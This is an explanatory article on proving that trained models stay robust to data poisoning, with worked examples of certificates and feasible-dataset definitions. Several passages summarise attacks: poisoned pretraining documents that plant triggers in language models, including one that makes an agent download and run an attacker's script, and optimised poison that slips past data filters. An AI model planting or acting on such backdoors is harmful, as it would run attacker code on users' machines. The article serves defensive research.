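# Certifying Properties of Trained Models Over Every Feasible Training Dataset

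## Data poisoning and what a certificate adds to testing

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An adversary who controls some of the data can do this without access to the model, because the developer trains on the altered data. A certificate against poisoning is a mathematical proof that a stated property of the trained model, such as classifying a particular image correctly, holds under every alteration of the data within a stated limit.

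### Training and its three kinds of poisoner

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, the developer picks starting values and the computer takes a small batch of training records. For each record, it computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error on that record changes as each parameter changes. It averages the gradients over the batch, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with the next batch. Once the developer fixes the starting values, the order of the records and settings such as the step size (the hyperparameters), the same dataset always yields the same parameters. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents training as a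 function M that takes a dataset and returns parameters. The nominal dataset, D, is the one the developer has. Changing a record in D may change the parameters that M returns.

Poisoners usually have one of three aims. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse overall, perhaps so much that it is unusable. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong on chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs alone. For example, an adversary might want a "fake news" classifier to pass every page from one website as real news. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then errs in the way the adversary chose. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites a lane-detection system that misreads road markings when it detects a traffic cone.

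Earlier work on poisoning large language models assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a big model comes to an implausible amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter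 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or worse behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered this a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models, then used only clean data to turn those models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs the attacker's script. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus and an innocent-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. With poison at 0.0005% (2,500 documents) and a rare string of characters as the trigger,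 the figure was 1.4% in a single training run, compared with zero on the same tasks without the trigger.

The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead used public web discussions to plant a preference for one named entity over another. After instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers), their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and their two largest kept under 15%. Their models were also smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Perhaps a memorised command survives later training better than a preference does.

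### What a failed attack proves

Ordinary testing will not find a backdoor like this. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A more suspicious developer would test against poisoning directly by taking a clean dataset, poisoning it with every attack in the literature, training a model on each poisoned version and measuring the damage.

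Each trial covers only one altered dataset. If the training set has 1,000 records with yes-or-no labels and the adversary may flip exactly ten labels, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible altered datasets, and each would need its own training run. An adversary who knows the defence will also look for a dataset that the tests missed. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) conclude in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a defence's success against known attacks does not show that it will hold against a new one.

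The following year, the same three researchers studied five filters that discard suspicious records before training (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). One filter removes any record far from its fifth-nearest neighbour, and another removes any record far from the centre of its class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so by the standard of the literature the defences worked. They then designed new attacks against these same filters. To beat the neighbour test, they put the poisoned records in tight clumps so that each had close neighbours. To beat the less sensitive filters, they used optimisation to place the poisoned records where they would raise the classifier's error as much as possible while all still passing the filter. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3%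 to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Sosnin and colleagues call this pattern an arms race, in which even the newest defence comes with no guarantee.

A successful attack shows that the defence fails on at least one dataset, but a failed attack shows only that the defence holds on the datasets the attack tried. A certificate rules out failure on the untried datasets as well, through an argument that covers every dataset the adversary could have produced from D. These are called the feasible datasets, and the set of them, T(D), is called the perturbation model. The certificate therefore also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the datasets they produce are in T(D).

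That proviso matters because the definition of T(D) usually includes a budget n, the largest number of records the adversary may alter. A proof for n = 100 gives no guarantee against an adversary who alters 250 documents. If, as Souly and colleagues' result suggests, the number of documents an attack needs hardly grows with the corpus, a developer can't rely on a large volume of clean data to keep the attack within the budget.

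### The easier case: a fixed model and a perturbed input

Certification is better known, and much more developed, for a different threat, in which the adversary alters the input to a trained model with fixed parameters. For instance, the adversary may change the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice. Certification then aims to prove that no such change within a given size alters the model's answer.

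A small example shows how such a proof works. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the right class beats a rival when the margin, its score minus the rival's, is positive. Suppose the input has two features, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and the margin is 2a − b = 0.7. If the adversary may shift each feature by at most 0.1, the worst move is to lower a and raise b, which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, to 0.4. Since the worst case is still positive, all of the infinitely many permitted inputs get the right label, and we know this without testing each one. If the adversary may shift each feature by 0.25, the worst case is 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05, so the property is false and no sound method can certify it.

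Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the general problem the same way, as finding the smallest margin over all permitted inputs for every rival class and checking that it is above zero. This is hard for a real network because the score passes through many layers of non-linear operations. The exact problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Many methods therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin, which is easier to find and, if positive, shows that the margin is positive too.

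This branch has had yearly competitions since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 sets of benchmark problems. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones.

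### When the parameters move as well

When training data is poisoned, the model's parameters are no longer fixed. An altered record in the first batch changes the first training step. The second step then starts from different parameters, so even its clean records yield different gradients, and the effect continues until the end of training. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that poisoning may influence every parameter of the trained model and therefore every later prediction.

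The mathematics is also harder. A layer of a network multiplies its parameters by the values from the previous layer. In a fixed model the parameters are known constants, but during poisoned training both the parameters and the values are unknown, and the proof has to account for their products in the forward computation, the gradients and the updates at every step. Methods for fixed models therefore cannot be applied unchanged, though their components can be reused.

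For example, a model could be trained by averaging ten users' ratings of a product, each between 0 and 1, with the average as its only parameter. All ten ratings in D are 0.8, so the average is 0.8. The property to certify, P, is that the average stays above 0.5 when an adversary replaces up to n ratings with any values in the range. The worst replacement value is 0, and each such replacement lowers the average by 0.08. P is therefore true for n = 3, where the lowest possible average is 0.56, but false for n = 4, where it is 0.48.

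A simpler method ignores the individual ratings and uses only the fact that replacing one of ten numbers between 0 and 1 can shift their average by at most 0.1. For n = 2, it computes a worst case of 0.6 and certifies P. For n = 3, it computes 0.5, which is not above 0.5, so it doesn't certify P, although P is true. A tester who knows only one attack, replacing ratings with 0.4, makes the opposite error. Four such replacements lower the average only to 0.64, so the tester wrongly declares the model safe for n = 4.

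### Sound, complete and exact

Those are the two possible errors, and each has a standard word for its absence.

| | The method certifies P | The method does not certify P |
|---|---|---|
| P holds on every feasible dataset | Correct | Missed certificate; a complete method never makes this error |
| P fails on some feasible dataset | False certificate; a sound method never makes this error | Correct |

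A sound method never certifies a false property, a complete method certifies every true one, and an exact method is both sound and complete. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough to make a method useful, since a method that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. The lazy method above is sound but incomplete, so when it returns no certificate, the user can't tell whether P is false or the bound is too loose. Exact methods remove that doubt but need far more computation, which is why most practical methods give up completeness and keep soundness. Methods with a weaker form of soundness, which Li and colleagues call "probabilistic", may issue a false certificate, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

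Papers use "verification" and "certification" differently. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, reserves "verification" for exact methods and "certification" for sound but incomplete ones. Li and colleagues use "complete verification" and "incomplete verification", and the 2026 paper on mixed-integer programming has "exact certification" in its title. The words "sound" and "complete" are therefore a safer guide to the kind of method than "verification" or "certification".

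### From 2017 to 2026

Certificates against poisoning began with simple models. In 2017 Steinhardt and colleagues derived approximate upper bounds on the damage to classifiers whose developer removes outliers before training. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) changed the training by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining the models' predictions by vote. In 2024 Sosnin, Müller and colleagues published a general framework for certifying ordinary gradient training without redesigning it, and the 2025 *Abstract Gradient Training* paper extended the approach to privacy and to the removal of data. The exact method of February 2026 is the first exact one for gradient-trained models, and so far it works on small linear ones. In the same month Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*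 (2026) applied partitioning and voting to text generation. They certified, among other things, an agent's choice of tools against an adversary who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. Their certificates cover the data used after pretraining, whereas the 250 documents of the 2025 experiment were in the pretraining corpus.

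## The guarantee written out

A certificate proves a statement of this form:

for every D̃ in T(D), P(M(D̃)) holds.

D̃ ("D tilde") is any feasible dataset, M(D̃) denotes the parameters that training on D̃ returns, and P is the property to certify. The guarantee is that the model has property P whichever feasible dataset the developer trains on.

Sosnin and colleagues use this form in *Abstract Gradient Training* and leave T, M and P open, so one statement covers many threats. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni use an earlier version in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019), where M builds a decision tree (a model that classifies by a chain of yes-or-no questions) and P is "input x gets the same class as it would from the tree trained on D". For text generators, Ghitu and Wicker certify that no token of an answer changes, or that the model doesn't produce one specific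 harmful output.

### Five labels and two training steps

Suppose D has five records, each of which is only a label: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The model has one parameter, θ. It outputs class 1 if θ is at least 0.4 and class 0 otherwise, and P is "the model outputs class 1". The error on a label y is ½(θ − y)². Its gradient is θ − y, so the average gradient over the five labels is θ minus their mean, m. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.5, each using all five labels:

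θ₁ = 0 − 0.5(0 − m) = 0.5m

θ₂ = 0.5m − 0.5(0.5m − m) = 0.75m

The final parameter θ is 0.75 times the mean label. For D, the mean is 0.8, so θ ends at 0.60. Flipping up to two labels gives sixteen possible datasets, which fall into five groups.

| Alteration | Datasets | Mean label | Final θ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Class 1 |
| One 1 becomes 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Class 1 |
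| The 0 becomes 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Class 1 |
| Two 1s become 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | Class 0 |
| One 1 becomes 0 and the 0 becomes 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Class 1 |

With a budget of one flip, T(D) consists of the six datasets in the top three rows. All six give class 1, so the table proves that the guarantee holds. With a budget of two flips, T(D) contains all sixteen datasets. Six of them give class 0, and any one of those six is enough to refute the guarantee.

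This method, enumeration, is exact, but it quickly requires too many training runs to be practical. Drews and colleagues count 92 decision trees for a toy problem with 13 records, of which up to two may be removed, and about 10⁴³² for a real dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s with up to 192 suspect records. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method includes a search that retrains the model on candidate sets of flipped labels, but they report that the search can cover every possibility only for very small budgets, such as four flips or fewer. If the adversary can also change real-valued features, T(D) is usually infinite, which makes enumeration impossible.

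### Weaker claims that sound similar

The easiest claim to check is P(M(D)), that the model trained on D has the property. In the example, θ is 0.60 on D, so the claim is true for any budget, and checking it doesn't show that a budget of one flip is safe and a budget of two is unsafe. An ordinary test score is a claim of this kind.

Another weaker claim is that P holds on most feasible datasets. This is useful when the errors in the data are accidental, but close to useless when someone chooses them. With two flips, P holds on ten of the sixteen feasible datasets, and the share grows quickly with the size of the dataset. With 500 labels in the same proportions, 400 of them 1s, and a budget of 134 flips, P fails only if all 134 flips are spent on 1s, which is true of fewer than one feasible dataset in 10¹⁵. A tester who altered labels at random would almost certainly never find a failure,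 but an adversary would produce one at the first attempt, because flipping 1s is the obvious thing to do.

The claim that P holds under the known attacks is also weaker, as the broken filters showed. In the five-label example, an attack that flips one label of each class leaves θ at 0.60, but flipping a different pair breaks the model.

A different "most" is easy to confuse with the one above. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, distinguish a procedure whose certificates are correct for any training set from one whose certificates are correct for most training sets a developer might collect. In the weaker version, "most" applies to D, and a correct certificate for a given D still covers every alteration within the budget.

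### What a fixed training procedure leaves out

M returns a single result for each dataset only because Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting values, the order of the records and the hyperparameters. Otherwise two models could differ for reasons unrelated to the adversary, and the proof would have to cover those differences too. They say their framework can relax these assumptions, but that doing so requires more computation and produces looser certificates.

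In the five-label example, the guarantee depends on where training starts. If training starts at θ₀ instead of 0, the two steps end at 0.25θ₀ + 0.75m. Starting from −0.4, the model trained on D ends at 0.50 and still outputs class 1, but a single flip can now bring θ down to 0.35, so the one-flip guarantee that held from a start of 0 fails. The algebra shows that the guarantee holds whenever θ₀ is at least −0.2. For a neural network there is no such formula, so a developer who wants a guarantee for ten random seeds must either prove it separately for each seed or prove it for a whole region of starting values.

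Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier on 100 images per network to try to prove that no slight change to the pixels would alter the answer. At one size of change, the proofs succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. Some of this spread may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how robust it is, because the verifier had five minutes for each proof. The proofs also concern altered inputs, not altered training data. Still, the spread is a good reason not to assume that a poisoning certificate for one seed carries over to the next, even if the two models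 perform similarly in ordinary tests.

Hyperparameters can also change whether the guarantee holds. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.5, training on the five labels takes θ directly to m. Two flips then lower θ only to 0.40, which still gives class 1, so the guarantee holds for a budget of two. But a developer who tries several step sizes and keeps the one that scores best on data the adversary may have altered gives the adversary some influence over the step size. A proof for one fixed step size doesn't cover that. The developer has to choose the hyperparameters without the suspect data, or count the whole tuning process as part of M.

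The order of the records made no difference above because each step used all five labels. Suppose training instead goes through the data once, one label at a time, again with step size 0.5. Each step moves θ halfway to the current label, so the last label has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In the order 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, training ends at 0.94, and the most damaging single flip, of the last label, lowers that to 0.44, so the guarantee holds for one flip. If the same five labels come in the order 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, training ends at 0.47, and the guarantee fails because flipping the fourth label lowers the result to 0.22.

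An adversary who controls the order of the training data is therefore a real threat. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the data, without changing any records, can ruin a model or give it a backdoor. Certificates that assume a fixed order don't cover this attack. Gao and colleagues avoid this assumption by considering adversaries who may reorder the data after altering it, but they use a specially designed training procedure to handle them.

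The fixed-order condition can fail even without a malicious reordering. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) require each poisoned record to take the same place in its batch as the original record. This is a natural requirement when the adversary edits or replaces records. But if the adversary deletes one, the later records may all move up a place, and a program that shuffles 999 records will generally produce a different order than when it shuffles 1,000, even with the same seed. Developers who rely on the certificate have to check that their training code keeps the places fixed.

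### When training is random

Fixing the seed amounts to assuming that the adversary knows it, because the proof covers every dataset, including the one an adversary would pick after studying the seed. That assumption may be too pessimistic if the developer draws the seed in secret after the adversary has acted. Let M(D̃, r) be the model produced by training on D̃ with random choices r, often called the coins. The guarantee then takes several forms, depending on who knows r and when they learn it.

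For example, suppose training picks one of the five labels at random and uses only that label. Training ends at 0.75 if the label is 1 and at 0 if the label is 0. Four of the five labels in D are 1, so the model trained on D outputs class 1 with probability 0.8. The adversary may flip one label.

| Statement | In symbols | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that P holds if the adversary sees the coins first | Probability over r that P(M(D̃, r)) holds for every D̃ in T(D) | 0 |
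| Chance that P holds if the coins are secret | Smallest value, over D̃ in T(D), of the probability that P(M(D̃, r)) holds | 0.6 |
| Class 1 stays the most probable output | For every D̃ in T(D), M(D̃, r) gives class 1 more often than class 0 | True |

An adversary who sees which label is drawn can flip it and always win, but one who must act before the draw can do no better than change a 1 to a 0, which leaves three 1s among the five labels.

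Gao and colleagues define both kinds of adversary and use the same idea to protect learning in general. If the adversary can replace b of m records, the developer trains on only √(m/b) records, drawn secretly at random. The chance that this sample includes any replaced record is at most √(b/m). With a million records and 100 replacements, the developer trains on 100 records and avoids all the replaced ones with probability at least 99%. But 999,900 records go unused, which is a severe loss, and the result doesn't provide certificates for individual predictions.

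Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that better design can, in theory, replace secrecy. They study noisy data, which no model in the chosen class fits perfectly, and an adversary who knows which test case to spoil. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that, in this setting, an adversary who can alter a small share of the training data can push the error of any deterministic procedure close to 100%. For example, suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the model predicts the majority result for the next toss. The number of heads is usually within about 100 of 5,000, so an adversary who knows the next toss and can alter 1% of the data can make the majority wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without poisoning.

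Randomised procedures avoid this. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that for every procedure with secret coins, there is another that does at least as well when the adversary sees the coins. The new procedure draws a number r between 0 and 1 and outputs class 1 if r is at most the old procedure's probability of outputting class 1. For the five labels, that probability is 0.8 on D and 0.6 after the worst flip. If r is at most 0.6, no single flip changes the answer, even if the adversary sees r. The new procedure therefore keeps class 1 with probability 0.6, the same as the old one with secret coins. The old one's probability dropped to 0 once the adversary saw the draw. The 0.6 is the probability before r is drawn, so if r turns out to be 0.7, the adversary can change the answer in that run. Using this method on a large model would also require working out the probabilities over many possible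 training runs.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies the most-probable-class statement in the table's last row. Its method covers training with deliberately added noise, which limits how much a few records can change the probability of each class. If the most probable class leads by enough on D, it stays ahead on every nearby dataset. Like the deterministic guarantee, this one holds for every D̃, but it applies to a vote over many random training runs, so it doesn't cover a single model that a developer trains once and deploys.

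### Adversaries who watch the training

So far the adversary has chosen the whole dataset in advance. A more capable adversary might watch the parameters change during training and choose each poisoned record in response. This brings no advantage when M is deterministic and T(D) contains every dataset the adversary could produce. Someone who knows the starting values, the order and the data can work out beforehand what each choice will lead to. However the adversary reacts, the resulting sequence of altered records is a dataset in T(D), so the proof already covers it. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly include adaptive adversaries in their threat model in the 2026 paper.

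The proviso about T(D) can fail when training goes through the data several times. A dataset D̃ contains one version of each record, but an adversary with access to the storage during training could supply one version on the first pass and another on the second. No single D̃ describes that. To cover this case, the developer would have to treat each appearance of a record as a separate record that the adversary may alter.

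Watching also helps the adversary when training involves chance events it can't predict. In the one-label example, access after the draw raised the adversary's success from 40% to 100%. Similarly, when a system keeps learning from users, nobody knows in advance what the honest users will submit. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for this case. In its model, a new record arrives at each step. With a fixed probability ε, the record comes from the adversary, who has seen everything up to that point and may submit anything from a permitted set. Otherwise it comes from the honest distribution.

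There is no final dataset here, so Bose and colleagues bound a long-run average instead. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm the adversary wants to maximise, and let θ′ be the parameter after the next update. Choose any function λ of the parameter, and let c be the largest value that

ℓ(θ) + (expected value of λ(θ′)) − λ(θ)

can take, over all parameters and all permitted poisoned records. Then c is an upper bound on the average harm. Bose and colleagues prove this with the theory of linear programming, but adding up the steps shows why it works. At each step the harm is at most c plus the expected drop in λ. Over many steps the drops cancel, apart from the first and last values of λ, and if λ is bounded, their share of the average shrinks to nothing.

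Suppose that 80% of honest labels are 1s, that 5% of arriving labels come from the adversary, and that each update moves θ halfway towards the label. Let the harm be the shortfall 0.8 − θ, and choose λ(θ) = −2θ. The terms in θ cancel and leave 0.04 − 0.05z, where z is the adversary's label. This is largest at z = 0, so c is 0.04 and the long-run average of θ is at least 0.76, whatever the adversary does. The adversary's best label is always 0, so it gains nothing by watching θ. Watching would help if the harm were the squared distance from 0.8, as in Bose and colleagues' example of estimating a mean, because the adversary could then push θ further in whichever direction it had already drifted.

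P can fail at some moments even though the average of 0.76 is well above the threshold of 0.4. Two 0s in a row take θ from 0.8 to 0.2, and the model outputs class 0 until more 1s arrive. The bound also depends on the honest distribution, which an online learner seldom knows in advance, so Bose and colleagues choose the hyperparameters on related datasets. For example, they tune on other pairs of digits before learning to tell 1s from 7s. In their image experiments, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the harm from the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified bound. Those experiments used linear classifiers, and they leave deep networks to future work.

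## Which datasets count as feasible

A certificate covers only the datasets in T(D), so two certificates with the same budget can cover very different adversaries. We can compare the usual choices of T(D) using a spam filter trained on four emails. Each record has one feature, the share of capital letters, and a label, 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The four records are (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0), (0.7, 1) and (0.9, 1).

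### Bounded changes, removal and replacement

Under the bounded model, the adversary picks up to n records and changes each one's features by at most ε and its label by at most ν. T(D) then contains every dataset in which

‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ν for each record i in some set I of at most n records,

and all other records stay as they were. The double bars stand for the size of a change. For features, Sosnin and colleagues take this to be the largest change to any single feature, so the adversary may alter every pixel of an image by up to ε. With n = 1, ε = 0.05 and ν = 0, the adversary can turn the email (0.3, 0) into (0.35, 0) but not into (0.4, 0), and can't shift two emails by 0.01 each.

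Setting ν to 0 gives clean-label attacks, which change no labels. Setting ε to 0 gives attacks on labels only, which are label flips when the labels are yes or no. If at most one label can be flipped, T(D) for the emails has five members: D itself and the four datasets with one wrong label. If the labels are numbers, ν can be small. For example, Sosnin and colleagues bounded the predictions of a steering model when up to 300 of the recorded steering angles may be off by 0.01.

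Because each change is limited, n can be very large. On household electricity data, the same researchers obtained non-vacuous error bounds even when the adversary could make a limited change to every record.

In the removal model, the adversary deletes a set S of records:

D̃ = D \ S, with |S| ≤ n.

For the emails and n = 1, this again gives five datasets, D and four sets of three emails. In the replacement model, the adversary also puts in a set S̃ of new records:

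D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ n.

The new records do not have to resemble the old ones. For example, the adversary could swap (0.9, 1) for (0.95, 0), an email almost entirely in capitals labeled "not spam".

If a developer can rule out altered features, T(D) is smaller and the proof doesn't have to cover preprocessing that depends only on the features. For example, Sosnin and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits to 32 numbers each before certifying a classifier against label flips. They computed the compression from the images alone, so label flips couldn't affect it. If the adversary could alter the images too, the compression would be part of M, and the proof would have to cover it.

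### What one unit of budget buys

*Deep Partition Aggregation* and Ghitu and Wicker measure the adversary's changes by the symmetric difference, D △ D̃, which is the set of records that appear in one dataset but not the other. Their feasible set is a ball around D:

T(D) = all D̃ with |D △ D̃| ≤ r.

With r = 1, the adversary can delete one email or add one, but can't replace one. Replacing (0.9, 1) with (0.95, 0) leaves the first record only in D and the second only in D̃, so the symmetric difference has size two. Flipping a label also produces a symmetric difference of size two, because (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 1) are different records. A certificate with radius r therefore covers edits to up to r/2 records, rounded down.

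Published results count changes to a dataset differently, which affects how they compare. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports certificates for at least half the test images against nine insertions or deletions. This covers edits to four records, since each edit counts as one deletion and one insertion. A variant of the method for label attacks reaches more than 300 edited labels, with each flip counted as one change. If the 0.5% in Ghitu and Wicker's result follows their definition of the ball, each edit again counts twice, so the result covers edits to 0.25% of the records.

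| Feasible set | One unit of budget | Cost of editing one record |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded changes (Sosnin and colleagues) | One record changed within ε and ν | 1, if the edit is small enough |
| Replacement (Sosnin and colleagues) | One record swapped for another | 1 |
| Removal (Drews and colleagues) | One record deleted | Not covered |
| Symmetric difference (*Deep Partition Aggregation*, Ghitu and Wicker) | One record inserted or deleted | 2 |

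Some methods also let the adversary alter the full budget of records in every training batch. Even when two budgets count records in the same way, changing one record may affect the bounds far more under one threat model than the other. In a small classification problem, Sosnin and colleagues found that flipping five labels widened their bounds about as much as slightly altering the features of 200 records.

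### When one guarantee covers another

If T₁(D) is contained in T₂(D), then a guarantee that P holds for the model trained on every dataset in T₂(D) also covers T₁(D), as long as M and P are the same for both. This is because every dataset D̃ in T₁(D) is also in T₂(D), so P(M(D̃)) holds. It also follows that if P fails for the model trained on even one dataset in T₁(D), the guarantee for T₂(D) is false.

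A certificate that holds over one set of datasets also holds over any subset of it. A certificate for ten label flips therefore covers five, and a certificate for ε = 0.1 covers ε = 0.05. Similarly, a certificate for n replacements covers n label flips, and a symmetric-difference certificate of radius 2n covers n replacements. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) applies the same rule to changes to a model's input, where a certificate against insertions, deletions and substitutions also holds against insertions alone.

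A guarantee that holds when one data point is replaced can fail when one is removed. Sosnin and colleagues describe replacement as a generalisation of removal, but in their formulas replacement keeps the dataset the same size as D, while removal makes it smaller. For example, suppose that training starts at θ = 64 and moves θ halfway towards each of five labels in turn, all of them 0, so that θ ends at 2. If an adversary may replace one label with a 1, replacing the last does the most damage, and θ ends at 2.5. Removing any label also removes a training step, so θ ends at 4. The property "θ is below 3" therefore holds after any single replacement but fails after any single removal. A developer who needs a guarantee for both can use the symmetric-difference ball of radius 2n, which contains every dataset reached by n replacements or by n removals.

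A larger feasible set usually means fewer certificates. Sosnin and colleagues compared different kinds of allowed changes to the dataset on a two-dimensional problem with 3,000 training records. The region of inputs without a certificate was smallest when records could be removed and largest when they could be replaced.

### Why arbitrary records need a limit

If a new record can contain any numbers, a single one can move an ordinary gradient-trained model as far as the adversary likes. Suppose a model predicts y as θx, with error ½(θx − y)² and therefore gradient (θx − y)x. At θ = 0.5, a record with x = 1,000 and y = −1,000 has a gradient of 1.5 million. Even averaged over a batch of 100, with a step size of 0.1, it moves θ by 1,500 in one step. Making x and y ten times larger makes the move a hundred times larger, so no finite bound on θ exists.

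One remedy is to clip each record's gradient to the range [−κ, κ] before averaging. With κ = 1, no record in the example can contribute more than 0.001 to a step, and swapping one record for another changes that step by at most 0.002. The swap still affects later steps, which start from a different θ, but the total change over a finite number of steps is now finite. Clipping alters the training procedure, so, as Sosnin and colleagues point out, the resulting bounds hold only if the developer also clips the gradients in the actual training run.

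The other remedy is to limit the values a record can contain. Pixel values and many physical measurements have a natural range, and a developer can force other inputs into a fixed range before training. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the largest gradient at θ = 0.5 is 1.5. Sosnin and colleagues use this remedy in their exact method and note that the range can cover the whole input space, so the adversary may still substitute any record that the system would accept.

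Partition-and-vote methods need neither remedy, because they assume that one bad record gives the adversary full control of one model's vote, and a vote can't be arbitrarily large.

### If the data in hand is already poisoned

Developers usually have the data only after the adversary has acted. In that case the adversary has turned an unknown clean dataset C into D, and the developer can only build T around D. This differs from the natural reading, in which D is clean and T(D) contains the datasets an adversary might turn it into.

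This is harmless if the relation between the datasets is symmetric, meaning that D is in T(C) exactly when C is in T(D). Replacement is symmetric because if the adversary swapped up to n records of C to make D, swapping the originals back turns D into C. The symmetric difference is the same in both directions by definition. In either case T(D) contains C, although the developer doesn't know which of its datasets is C.

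Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction certified stable if every feasible dataset leads to the same prediction as D, and certified correct if every feasible dataset leads to the right one. If a prediction is certified stable, the developer's model makes the same prediction as a model trained on the clean data C. That prediction may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data make mistakes too. Ghitu and Wicker therefore stress that partition-and-vote certificates don't assume clean training data.

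T(D) doesn't contain every dataset the adversary could have made from C, though. Suppose the adversary replaced one record of C to get D. Replacing a different record instead would have produced a dataset that differs from D in two records, so a budget of one around D doesn't cover it. To cover every dataset the adversary could have made, the developer needs a budget of 2n around D. This matters if, for example, the developer plans to collect the data again and wants a guarantee for the next model too.

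Bounded changes are symmetric when ε is a fixed distance, but not when it is a percentage. An adversary who may change a value by 10% can lower 100 to 90. If the developer then allows a 10% change from 90, the developer's set only includes values up to 99, which excludes the original 100.

Removal is not symmetric. If the adversary deleted records, C is larger than D, so the removal set, which contains only D and smaller datasets, does not include C. For example, suppose a model outputs class 1 if at least 80% of its training labels are 1s, and D has three labels, all 1s. Removing any one label leaves only 1s, so the prediction stays the same. But if C was 1, 1, 1, 0 and the adversary deleted the 0, only 75% of the labels in C are 1s, and the model trained on C outputs class 0.

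The removal set does work against an adversary who only adds records, because deleting the additions restores C. Drews and colleagues use it this way, defining the set as every dataset the attacker could have started from. In their example, a developer suspects that ten records came from an attacker but doesn't know which ten. Their proofs about removing records therefore protect against insertion. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who edits existing records or gets inconvenient ones taken down before the developer collects the data.

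### Backdoors and triggered inputs

A backdoor attack also alters the input after training, so its certificate has a second "for every". Let V(x) be the set of inputs the adversary can make from x by adding a trigger, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs. The guarantee is

for every D̃ in T(D) and every x* in V(x), the model M(D̃) gives an output in S for x*.

S may contain answers other than the correct one. For example, Sosnin and colleagues suggest that mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe, but the reverse is not.

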